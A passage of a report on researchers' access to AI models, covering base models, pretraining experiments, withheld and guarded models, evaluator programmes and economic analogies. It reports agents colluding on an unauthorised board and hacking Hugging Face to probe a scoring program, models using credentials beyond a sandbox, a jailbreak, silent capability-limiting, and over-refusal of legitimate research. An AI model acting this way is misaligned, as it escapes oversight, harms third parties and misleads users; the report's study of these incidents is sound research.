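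The much stronger GPT-4 base model was never on general sale. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly offered it to researchers in 2023, but accounts differ on how easy it was to get. Some people recall that OpenAI gave it to most outsiders who asked, and that few were interested because the assistant was much more useful. The forum thread *Impressions from base GPT-4* describes access as given "very selectively for research purposes". janus, who had used the model, offered only general impressions there while waiting for OpenAI's permission to share its outputs, so other people had little to check.

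OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to offer outsiders a base version of any current flagship model as a regular service. OpenAI's free ChatGPT programme for academics doesn't change this. Axios reports that it is aimed at mathematics and the sciences, while people who study AI itself have been asking for weights and training data. OpenAI and Anthropic reply that restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse. As with fine-tuning, that argument is weaker for access through an API, although a base model hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

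### Which open releases include earlier stages

Researchers now depend on open-weight releases for base models. The table gives some examples.

| Release | Versions available | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | Base, the stages of post-training, and intermediate checkpoints | Published |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | Base and assistant, up to 405 billion parameters | Not published |
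| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | Base and assistant | Not published |
| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | Two base versions and a lightly trained assistant | Described in outline |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | Assistant only | Not published |

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant can show that a trait appeared during post-training, but not at which stage. Copies of the model from each stage would help prevent errors like janus's mistaken explanation, but few developers release them. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) says this shortage has held back research on what post-training does. It calls the earlier OLMo models a notable exception because the Allen Institute released versions from four stages at 7 and 13 billion parameters. It also mentions similar sets for Llama 3.1 and Instella.

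When a developer releases only the assistant version of a model, a researcher can try to undo the post-training. Jack Morris tried this with gpt-oss-20b. According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base*, prompts didn't work, so he altered the model itself, and it stopped reasoning step by step and went back to continuing generic text. The altered model may be a useful source of natural-looking text, but it is poor evidence about where a trait came from, because some effects of post-training may have survived and nobody outside OpenAI can compare it with the real base model.

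### Why a base model may not be a clean baseline

A model labelled "base" may still have seen assistant-like text in training. Since late 2022, ChatGPT's answers and articles about how chatbots behave have become common on the web, so a recent base model may well reply like a polite assistant when given a question in a chat format.

Developers also add such text on purpose. The American company Arcee AI claims that most base releases have some instruction data (examples of requests and good answers) "baked in". Developers usually add this data in the later phases of pretraining, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T-checkpoint offer rare look*. Alibaba, for instance, mixed instruction data into the pretraining of Qwen2. A researcher who finds an assistant's habit in such a model can't conclude that it came from ordinary human writing.

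Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* describes the full pretraining run of a 400-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens, which took 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia B300 GPUs. Arcee also published an earlier copy of the model, called TrueBase, from the 10-trillion-token mark. This copy predates any instruction data and the final phase of pretraining, in which developers reduce the size of each training step. Arcee recommends it for research and probing, but loading it alone takes 800 GB of memory, or ten 80 GB GPUs.

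TrueBase's training data includes some synthetic text. More than 8 trillion of the full base model's 17 trillion training tokens are synthetic, mostly rephrased from existing text, and Arcee doesn't say how many of them are in the first 10 trillion, which TrueBase was trained on. Comparing the two models also doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction data, because the full model was trained on 7 trillion more tokens and with a lower learning rate.

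Contamination has already misled researchers on a related question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes experiments in which Qwen base models improved on benchmarks after reinforcement learning with random rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the models had probably seen very similar problems in pretraining. Researchers who credited their own training methods for such gains may have been measuring what the models had already learned.

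Some researchers valued davinci-002 long after better models existed. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) used it as a "relatively 'clean'" example of a model before alignment, on the grounds that newer base models such as Llama or Mistral may have trained on the output of other models. OpenAI never published davinci-002's weights, so nobody outside the company can now extend that comparison. Contaminated training data will also become a bigger problem for the experiments described above, because future base models will have been trained on the papers on emergent misalignment.

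### Pretraining a model to test the effect of its data

The most direct way to find out how a body of text affects a model is to pretrain one model with it and another without it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with text about AI to test whether models behave badly partly because so much of their training text describes AI behaving badly. Geodesic Research, a small group in Cambridge, England, ran the project.

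The team compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

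The test gave each model a scenario and two actions, one of them misaligned. The "article" questions had matching synthetic documents, about 2,800 of each kind per question. The "textbook" questions had no such documents, so they test whether the effect carries over to new situations. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices by the base models.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Article questions | Textbook questions |
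|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9 | 6 |

The fall to 9 and 6 per cent is large and also appears on the textbook questions. The rise to 51 per cent is much weaker evidence. The two options were shown in both orders, so a model that chose at random, or always picked the first, would score 50 per cent. The extra documents about misaligned AI may therefore have removed a slight preference for the good option without creating a preference for the bad one, and they had no effect on the textbook questions. The team had the resources for only one run per condition, so the smaller gaps may also come from chance differences between runs.

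All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made misaligned choices 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on extra documents about aligned AI. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI was also less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. They also found that their method doesn't protect a model against emergent misalignment.

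Each full run took about 20,000 GPU-hours on H100s, close to the 16,000 or so estimated by the training-time formula used earlier. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, one run costs $50,000, and a single server with eight GPUs would need more than three months for it. The team thanks Lindley Lentati, Cambridge Inference and the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, which runs the Isambard machines, for the computing power. The team avoided one run by reusing a model that Kyle O'Brien and colleagues had pretrained for another study.

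A much cheaper version worked almost as well. The team trained the finished base model on a further billion tokens, half of them from documents about aligned AI. After post-training, this model made misaligned choices 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model that had such documents throughout. If the cost scales with the number of tokens, the extra training takes about 36 GPU-hours, or $90, plus the cost of writing the documents. A researcher with an open base model could try dozens of kinds of text for less than the price of one full run. However, these are small models answering multiple-choice questions, and their makers say they are well behind the frontier.

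### Whether base models matter for safety

Hardly anyone outside research uses a base model, so it is reasonable to argue that safety work should concentrate on the assistants people talk to. The Geodesic experiment partly supports this. Someone who tested only the base models would have concluded that training on documents about misaligned AI was slightly harmful, but the finished assistant trained on them was better than the ordinary one.

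But someone who had tested only the assistants would have seen that these documents helped and had no reason to suspect that the benefit came from an interaction with post-training, which another developer's post-training might not reproduce. The stage at which a trait appears also affects how to remedy it. On Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers describe the assistant as a character that the model simulates, drawing on what it learned in pretraining. If that is roughly right, post-training may suppress a villainous character without removing the model's ability to play one, and later fine-tuning on insecure code could bring it back.

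In exploratory work, base models have so far been more useful for explaining surprising results than for finding them. Betley noticed emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, an assistant, and his colleagues later used base models to rule out explanations. A funder who had to choose would probably get more new findings by funding access to strong assistants than to base models. But the strongest effects often appear in closed models whose base versions outsiders can't use. For example, only OpenAI can check whether GPT-4.1 was already more prone to emergent misalignment than GPT-4o before either model became an assistant.

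## Models that are withheld, guarded or retired

OpenAI doesn't sell access to the base version of GPT-4.1 at any price. Developers also keep some finished models private or offer them only to a few approved customers. They block certain uses of the models they do sell, and they eventually shut down old ones.

### Five causes of the model access gap

Cleo Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* (2026) gives five reasons why outsiders may have worse models than a developer's staff, starting with the one Nardo expected to matter most. The developer may never release its best model, or may release it months after its own staff started using it. Safeguards may block outsiders' requests but not those of staff. Outsiders may not be able to afford the model, or may hit limits on how many requests they can send. Staff may also be able to fine-tune the model for their own tasks when outsiders can't.

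Nardo wrote in July 2026, mainly about outsiders who want to use AI to speed up their own research. For them, a fixed delay can become more costly over time. If *U*(*t*) is the speed-up from the best internal model at time *t*, and outsiders' models are *δ* behind, the insiders' advantage is

*U*(*t*) / *U*(*t* − *δ*)

This ratio stays constant if *U* grows exponentially and rises if *U* grows faster. Nardo quotes a forecast for software research in which a three-month delay gives insiders a 1.4-fold advantage in June 2028 and about a 9-fold advantage in February 2029. These numbers are very speculative, and Nardo expects them to overstate the gap because AI will probably help less with much of what outsiders do.

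One reply to the essay distinguishes using a model to speed up research from studying the model itself, and considers access for the two about equally important. Nardo ranked fine-tuning last because a model tuned for its developer's tasks will probably do well on outsiders' tasks too, but that doesn't help someone who wants to know what fine-tuning does to a model. According to the reply, people who study models especially need fine-tuning, access to the model's internals and prefilling. A delay may also hurt them less, since an experiment can still work if it starts three months late, but one that needs fine-tuning can't run without it.

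Cost is the easiest of the five causes for a funder to address, and Nardo thinks philanthropists could cover even steeply rising prices. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for their strongest public models. These prices are twice the illustrative ones used earlier, so the input for 200 long agent runs would cost $3,200 instead of $1,600.

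### Models the public cannot use

In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic announced on 9 June that anyone could use Fable 5, which has strict safeguards. Mythos 5, the same model with some of the safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It replaced Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations had lobbied for access for two months before Anthropic extended access to more than 200 companies and governments.

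Anthropic had planned to release Mythos widely in February. *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company delayed the release by four months to strengthen its safeguards. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June because of a jailbreak, a way around its safeguards, and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

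An executive order from the same month may add to such delays. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the US government would get a voluntary preview of some new models under the order, before any other trusted partner sees them. The threshold that determines which models are covered is classified, so outsiders can't tell in advance which ones they will have to wait for.

OpenAI restricts access to particular abilities of a model. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI defines a model at this level as one that, given suitable tools, can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without step-by-step human help. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers would get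 the model's full capabilities.

OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, altogether. The company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within the scope of its instructions or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Those faults would make the model more interesting to people who study model behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November.

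| Model | Who could use it in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anyone, with strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (the same model) | Approved users in cybersecurity and biomedical research |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Paying customers, with separate checks for cybersecurity functions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No public release |
| Anthropic's "Model 4" | No public release |

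The last row comes from thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which discusses a report on Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. According to thezvi, the estimate refers to Model 4, while the released Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the earlier Model 3. METR had tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the released variant. Therefore, even approved users of Mythos don't have access to Anthropic's strongest model.

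Nardo put the chance that the Mythos generation would be the last that almost anyone could buy at perhaps 10 per cent. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since then, so this pessimistic scenario hasn't come true so far.

### Which outsiders get access

Companies have mostly given special access to organisations that protect important computer systems or test for specific dangers. Nardo points out that Project Glasswing chose organisations for their critical software rather than for their own security. Geodesic, which ran the pretraining experiment on text about AI, would not have been chosen, however good its security. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* named "safety testers" among the groups the company planned to add.

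Evaluators who test models before release often get versions that the public cannot buy. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, the model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. An outsider with the public version would have learned much less about what the model can do.

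The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, shows how useful such versions can be. It compares versions of the same model with different safeguards, including an unreleased "railfree" version with no biological safeguards. An early version with only the outer filters switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, and it refused less often than comparable test versions of earlier models. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with all safeguards had refused throughout, so an ordinary customer could not have noticed the weakness.

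This kind of access depends on the developer's goodwill. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had for the first time left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Two months later, AISI was one of the testers of Mythos 5.2.

METR has the most extensive known access to Anthropic of any outside evaluator. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

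Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the first tier, which includes SecureBio, do narrowly defined investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR is in the third, with publication rights similar to the second tier's and employee-like access. Experts quoted in the article worry about the evaluators' independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

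Outsiders don't always know who has access to what. In the replies to Nardo, someone from Apollo Research, another evaluator, wrote that the organisation did not have a version of Fable without the strict limits on AI research. A METR employee would not describe METR's access to that model beyond what it had already published. One participant defended such silence, arguing that other organisations might otherwise pester the developer for the same terms and make it less willing to grant any. Others thought this a poor reason, since a developer can easily say no. The critics seem right about models already on sale, because researchers who can't reproduce an evaluator's result need to know what access the evaluator had to tell whether safeguards were the cause.

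### What METR found in OpenAI's records

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR then examined the agents' actions, reasoning and messages to each other, and published its findings in August as a "brief independent investigation".

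About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to get the answers.

Hugging Face could investigate the break-in on its own systems, but it was unlikely to have learned from those systems what the agents had written to each other or why they attacked. The episode would also be hard for an outside researcher to recreate, because the safeguards on public models block much of the work such an evaluation involves, and the researcher would have to know which features of the original setting mattered. A modest grant could cover the agent runs, since 1,200 runs that each read two million tokens would cost $9,600 at the illustrative prices.

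METR's conclusion about motive is less certain than its counts of agents and messages, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its behaviour. Anyone testing another explanation would need the same records.

Records of what models do outside tests may become more important as models get better at recognising tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine them. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent. But the 5.2 models' outputs mentioned suspicion of a test more often than those of any other recent Claude model. The lower rate may reflect better behaviour, more caution during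 tests, or both. To separate these explanations, a researcher could suppress the signs of suspicion in the model's activations or look at how it behaves in ordinary use, but few people outside Anthropic can do either.

### Refusals on guarded models

Most outside researchers use the guarded public versions, and they disagree about how much the safeguards hinder their work. Nardo had not seen safety researchers complain about refusals and didn't expect safeguards to contribute much to the gap. Several people replied that they were already having trouble with them.

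One of them worked on AI control, which develops ways to use models safely even if they can't be trusted. This person called cybersecurity safeguards "a huge issue" for the work, including on Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model than Fable. A strategy researcher at Forethought, a research organisation, had used Fable for about five days, mostly to review documents and think through arguments, and was blocked "reasonably often". The METR employee thought that constantly running into Fable's safeguards would seriously hamper METR's measurements of how well AI can do AI research.

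Another reply claimed that Fable blocked anything involving pretraining, even of toy models. But someone else had used about two million tokens on small language models and an unusual architecture of their own, with no trouble from the filter on the day they wrote. The first person then looked back and found fewer blocked requests than they remembered, partly because they had given up quickly. They had also switched to Fable in the middle of a long conversation with another model, so something earlier in it may have triggered the filter. A third participant was blocked in the chat application when Fable wrote about "spiking" neural networks, which imitate nerve cells, but was not blocked when using the API.

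These reports show that the blocks affect some legitimate work, but not how often. Anthropic's figures don't show how often the blocks affect safety researchers either. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but most users do nothing resembling safety research. Fable returned in July with a new filter that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Cybersecurity Dive.

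Help Net Security reports that Anthropic has since counted about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with reductions of 60 per cent for cybersecurity and 40 per cent for biology. OpenAI, by contrast, tightened the limits in GPT-6.2 and acknowledges that this restricts some legitimate research on security flaws, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The GPT-6.2 models are also less helpful than GPT-6 Astra with cybersecurity tasks that OpenAI permits.

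Safeguards can distort an experiment as well as stop it. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Anthropic supplies an answer from Opus 4.8 if the topic is cybersecurity and from Opus 5 if it is biology. If a researcher compares Fable's answers to harmless and dangerous-sounding requests, many answers to the dangerous-sounding ones may come from a different model, and the researcher could mistake a difference between models for an effect of the wording. Researchers should record which model wrote each answer and report how many answers they had to exclude.

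Hidden safeguards are worse than visible ones because a researcher who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether a safeguard held the model back or the model was unable to do better. Fable 5's documentation stated that the model would recognise requests aimed at developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. For this reason, the person with the pretraining complaint had stopped using Fable for such work, even where it didn't refuse. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, describes the outcry over the policy. Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised and promised to make these limits visible.

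### Programmes for vetted users

Nardo expected that if refusals became a serious problem, checking users' identities would solve it. Anthropic and OpenAI both have programmes that do this for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers on 6 October and acknowledged that Anthropic's public models "block most cyber work". The table reflects the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of early December.

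| Tier | Work covered | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Defending systems, analysing malware, checking for flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on computer systems | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

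All three tiers include Mythos, which only selected organisations could use in June. An independent security researcher with a passport and a phone can now apply for access and may get a decision in two days. Universities can apply as organisations. The US government takes part in reviews for the highest tier.

The conditions suit security teams better than people running automated experiments. Anthropic requires participants to let it keep their data unless they are exempt. From 15 December, it will stop accepting API keys in the lowest tier, so researchers may have to change the programs that send their prompts.

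A larger problem is that the programmes cover only a few fields. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) invites applications for Mythos from organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. A participant in Nardo's discussion mentioned OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber but knew of no programme that relaxes the limits on AI research. Someone studying persuasion, deception or the effects of training could apply only if the work also counted as cybersecurity or biomedicine. Even then, approval would relax the safeguards on a finished model but would not provide a base model, a fine-tuning service or access to activations.

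OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* was closer to what behavioural researchers need. It invited safety researchers in general to explore the company's next models before release. OpenAI called the terms flexible, although the examples it gave were evaluations of specific threats and demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Applications closed on 10 January 2025.

### Retired models and silent changes

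Even a model that anyone can pay to use is available only for a limited time. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months' notice for specialised versions. It may give only two weeks' notice for preview models, and it can shorten any of these periods if it has safety or compliance concerns.

On 11 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-5 and o3 from the API on 11 December, along with their pro versions and the smaller GPT-5 models. The version of GPT-5 being retired dates from August 2025, so researchers will have had about 16 months to study it. They will have had almost 20 months to study o3.

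These are the two models that gave themselves a project in all three of their runs in Szeider's study of agents without a task. After 11 December, other researchers generally won't be able to repeat the runs or try another prompt. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as a replacement. If GPT-5.6 Sol turned to philosophy instead of starting a project, researchers couldn't tell whether Szeider's result was due to chance or the newer model behaves differently.

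Six months is short for academic work. A researcher who read the notice and applied for OpenAI's credits in July might not have received them until November, one month before the removal. Paying may extend access in some cases, because OpenAI tells customers they can ask its sales team about dedicated capacity for a retired model. The company gives no price and doesn't promise to agree.

Results from a model can also change before it is retired. An undated name, such as "gpt-4-turbo-preview", points to a dated version, and the developer can switch it to another. Recording the dated version solves that problem, but the safeguards around that version can still change. Fable 5 returned in July under the same name with a different filter, so a researcher who repeated a June experiment could have had more answers blocked even though the model itself was unchanged.

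### Account suspensions and legal protection

People who study harmful behaviour often have to send requests that look like misuse. Anthropic's terms for vetted cybersecurity users prohibit "any request with stated malicious intent" in every tier, but a researcher would have to send one to learn how a model responds when a user announces a harmful purpose. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

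Losing an account can end a project, because a suspension would cut researchers off from any model they had trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which is now closing. Even if suspensions are rare, researchers might reasonably avoid some experiments that could lead to one. This caution is hard to measure because experiments that are never run produce no published results.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit to a "safe harbour" for good-faith safety research. The legal part is a promise not to take legal action against such researchers, and the technical part protects them from losing their accounts. Researchers need both, because a company can stop an experiment by closing an account, even if it never sues.

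However, someone planning an attack could claim to be doing research. A company could reduce that risk by registering researchers in advance, but this would bring back some of the delays and exclusions of the vetting programmes. It could instead judge disputed cases afterwards, by whether the person limited the possible harm and reported what they found. That would suit exploratory work better, since researchers often can't say in advance which requests they will need to send. But it would only help if the company kept the account open, or at least preserved any fine-tuned models, while it reviewed the case.

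### Access levels for appointed evaluators

The European Union's Code of Practice deals with a narrower group, the evaluators who assess a model's most serious risks. It asks companies to give them "appropriate" access, including, where appropriate, to the versions "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". The appropriate standard may be "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". The Code doesn't explain what these terms mean in practice, so Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to match them.

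| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Term in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and outputs | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internal values or output probabilities | Substantial | The state of the art | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access, including activations | Comprehensive | More innovative | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

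The levels would make evaluation reports easier to compare, since "external testing" can mean anything from a few days of prompting to work with the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues also argue that deeper access helps avoid false negatives. They acknowledge that evaluators could leak trade secrets or misuse a model, but think companies can manage this risk with access controls, confidentiality agreements and other methods that auditors use elsewhere. The match between the levels and the Code is their own interpretation and may change as practices improve.

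Open-ended research would gain little from these levels, even if every company adopted them. They apply to evaluations of dangerous capabilities, where the evaluator knows beforehand what to look for. They also fit a release schedule. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted its final report on 13 November. That is 15 working days, fewer than the 20 the Code treats as enough for most evaluations. Betley's discovery of emergent misalignment took longer, including a month when his training file sat among failed experiments.

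An evaluator may still find something unexpected, as SecureBio did with the missing refusals. But if that happens near the end of the period, there may be no time to run the control experiments that would explain it. METR's staff are better able to follow up surprises under their arrangement with Anthropic, because they can investigate incidents and internal practices as well as test models. So far, Anthropic has given six people that access.

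## What other sciences show about funding access instead of projects

It is hard to measure what AI research loses when outsiders have only shallow access to models. Economists have tackled the same problem in other sciences with natural experiments, in which an event changes conditions for one group of researchers but not for a similar group. In several cases, the event made a research tool cheaper or removed restrictions on it. Economists have also compared scientists on project grants with scientists whose funder lets them choose their own work.

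### Engineered mice

Medical researchers use mice with altered genes to study human diseases. In the 1990s, the American company DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of making such mice. The Cre-lox method switches off a gene in a particular tissue or organ, and the Onco method inserts genes that make a mouse prone to cancer or other diseases. DuPont's licence required annual reports on the progress of experiments, limited informal exchanges of mice between academics and gave the company a share of the revenue from any later commercial product. The Scientist reports that a researcher named Rajewsky had to fill in a DuPont form every time a colleague asked for one of the mice Rajewsky had created.

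The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, negotiated an agreement with DuPont on Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and another on Onco mice a year later. Academics then only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). DuPont kept its commercial rights, and the Cre-lox agreement still excluded some uses, such as work on agricultural plants.

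*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) measured what happened after the agreements. Scientists announce each new type of mouse in a journal article, and others usually cite that article when they use the mouse. The study followed citations to 28 articles on Cre-lox mice and 102 on Onco mice. It compared them with citations to 1,895 articles on "knock-out" mice, which lack a particular gene, and 146 on mice with spontaneous mutations. The University of Utah had a patent on the knock-out method but never enforced it, so the agreements did not change access to the comparison mice.

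Citations to an article change as it ages, so a simple before-and-after count would be misleading. In simplified form, the study estimates

*E* = (*T*₁/*T*₀) / (*C*₁/*C*₀)

*T*₀ and *T*₁ are annual citations to the Cre-lox and Onco articles before and after the agreements, and *C*₀ and *C*₁ are the same figures for the comparison articles. If *E* is 1.3, the agreements raised citations 30 per cent above the level expected from the comparison group. The full model also adjusts for each article's usual citation rate, its age and the calendar year. It treats the year of each agreement and the following year separately, because new research takes time to be published.

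| Citations counted | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| All | +30% |
| In the first three years after the two-year delay | +22% |
| In later years | +43% |
| To Cre-lox articles | +47% |
| To Onco articles | +27% |
| In 50 leading journals | +41% |
| By senior authors who had not cited the mouse before | +38% |
| By senior authors who had | +13%, not statistically significant |
| By institutions that had not cited the mouse before | +27% |
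| By institutions that had | +13% |

Newcomers supplied about 90 per cent of the additional citations, according to the estimates in the table. This is partly because they already supplied most citations. In an average year, 11.7 new senior authors and 3.9 returning ones cited an article in the sample, so newcomers would have supplied three quarters of the increase even if both numbers had risen by the same percentage. "New" means new to that mouse, so the newcomers include established scientists who changed subject.

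The newcomers seem to have brought new topics. Usually, the longer scientists have worked with a mouse, the fewer new keywords appear in the papers that cite it. According to the American Economic Association, the Cre-lox and Onco articles began to attract more new keywords after 1999, while the knock-out articles continued to attract fewer.

The type of research that grew depended on which restriction DuPont had lifted. Before 1998, most academics could get Cre-lox mice only through personal contacts, and the agreement on those mice led to more citations in basic research journals. Academics could already get Onco mice from the non-profit Jackson Laboratory, but using them without a licence was legally risky, especially in applied work. Citations in applied journals rose after the Onco agreement.

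NIH negotiated because scientists wanted these mice, so demand might have been growing anyway. However, Murray and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the citation trends of the restricted mice and the knock-out mice before the agreements. A more serious limitation is that some researchers may have switched to Cre-lox and Onco mice from other kinds. Their papers would count as growth for those mice even if the total amount of mouse research stayed the same.

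In the final version of their study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice. A fall was possible because opening a tool could discourage people from inventing new ones.

### Satellite images

Landsat is a series of American satellites that have photographed the Earth since 1972. A private agency ran the programme from 1985 to 1995, charged $4,400 per image and banned sharing. When the government took it back in 1995, the price fell to $2,500 and scientists could share images. A typical study needed about six images, so the cost of its images fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had them.

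*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) analyses about 24,000 publications that used or mentioned Landsat, a satellite imaging programme. Because of clouds and technical faults, some parts of the world had many good images by 1985 and others had few. Cheaper access should help researchers more where there are more images to buy, so the study divides the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles across and compares blocks that had above-median coverage to the rest.

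After 1995, the number of papers per block roughly tripled in the well-covered areas relative to the others. Papers with at least 100 citations increased sixfold, but such papers are rare (about one a year for every 500 blocks), so this estimate depends on few cases. The results held when the researchers excluded China, where science was growing quickly. Landsat research had also grown disproportionately in a separate comparison with more than 50,000 other papers in earth and environmental science.

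Much of the growth came from universities ranked below the top 50 and from countries outside the high-income group. The researchers also compared papers by newcomers with papers that had at least one author who had used Landsat during the commercial period. Newcomers' papers introduced 3,982 new study locations and the others 1,965. Newcomers published more papers, but each was also 15 per cent more likely to introduce a new location. Their abstracts contained an average of 2.49 new words, compared with 1.73 in the other group. Some of these words came from research on a freshwater snail that spreads disease in China, a subject that Western scientists might well have ignored.

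The results on diversity are weaker evidence than those on the number of papers. Nagaraj and colleagues call the diversity results descriptive because they aren't based on comparing well-covered and poorly covered blocks. Someone who started a career in 1998 counts as a newcomer even if they would have bought images at the old price. The study also can't separate the effect of the price cut from that of the permission to share, although sharing may have mattered more to researchers who couldn't afford even $15,000.

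Landsat images became free in 2008. *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy* reports that downloads rose substantially and that other space programmes, including Europe's Copernicus, adopted similar policies.

### A cheap motion sensor

Microsoft released the Kinect, a motion sensor for its Xbox games console, in November 2010. Outsiders soon hacked it to work with ordinary computers, which gave researchers a cheap alternative to specialised motion-sensing equipment. At National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, Hao-Chuan Wang's team used one to record people's gestures and speech in conversation. They chose it partly because it was widely available, according to Microsoft's *Kinect for Windows helps decode the role of hand gestures during conversations*.

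In *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, Teodoridis (2018) used the hack to study how the cost of a technology affects who works together. When the cost fell sharply, teams had less need for specialists in motion sensing, and specialists from other fields could take part more easily. The study concerns the make-up of teams, so it doesn't establish that the research improved.

The same could happen in AI research when a service trains large open models for its customers. A psychologist with an idea about how models acquire habits would no longer need a colleague who can split a model across dozens of GPUs, but would still need to know how to design a training set and check the results. Nagaraj and colleagues cite life sciences research that found access alone may not lead to publications if people lack experience and other resources.

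### Scientists funded as people

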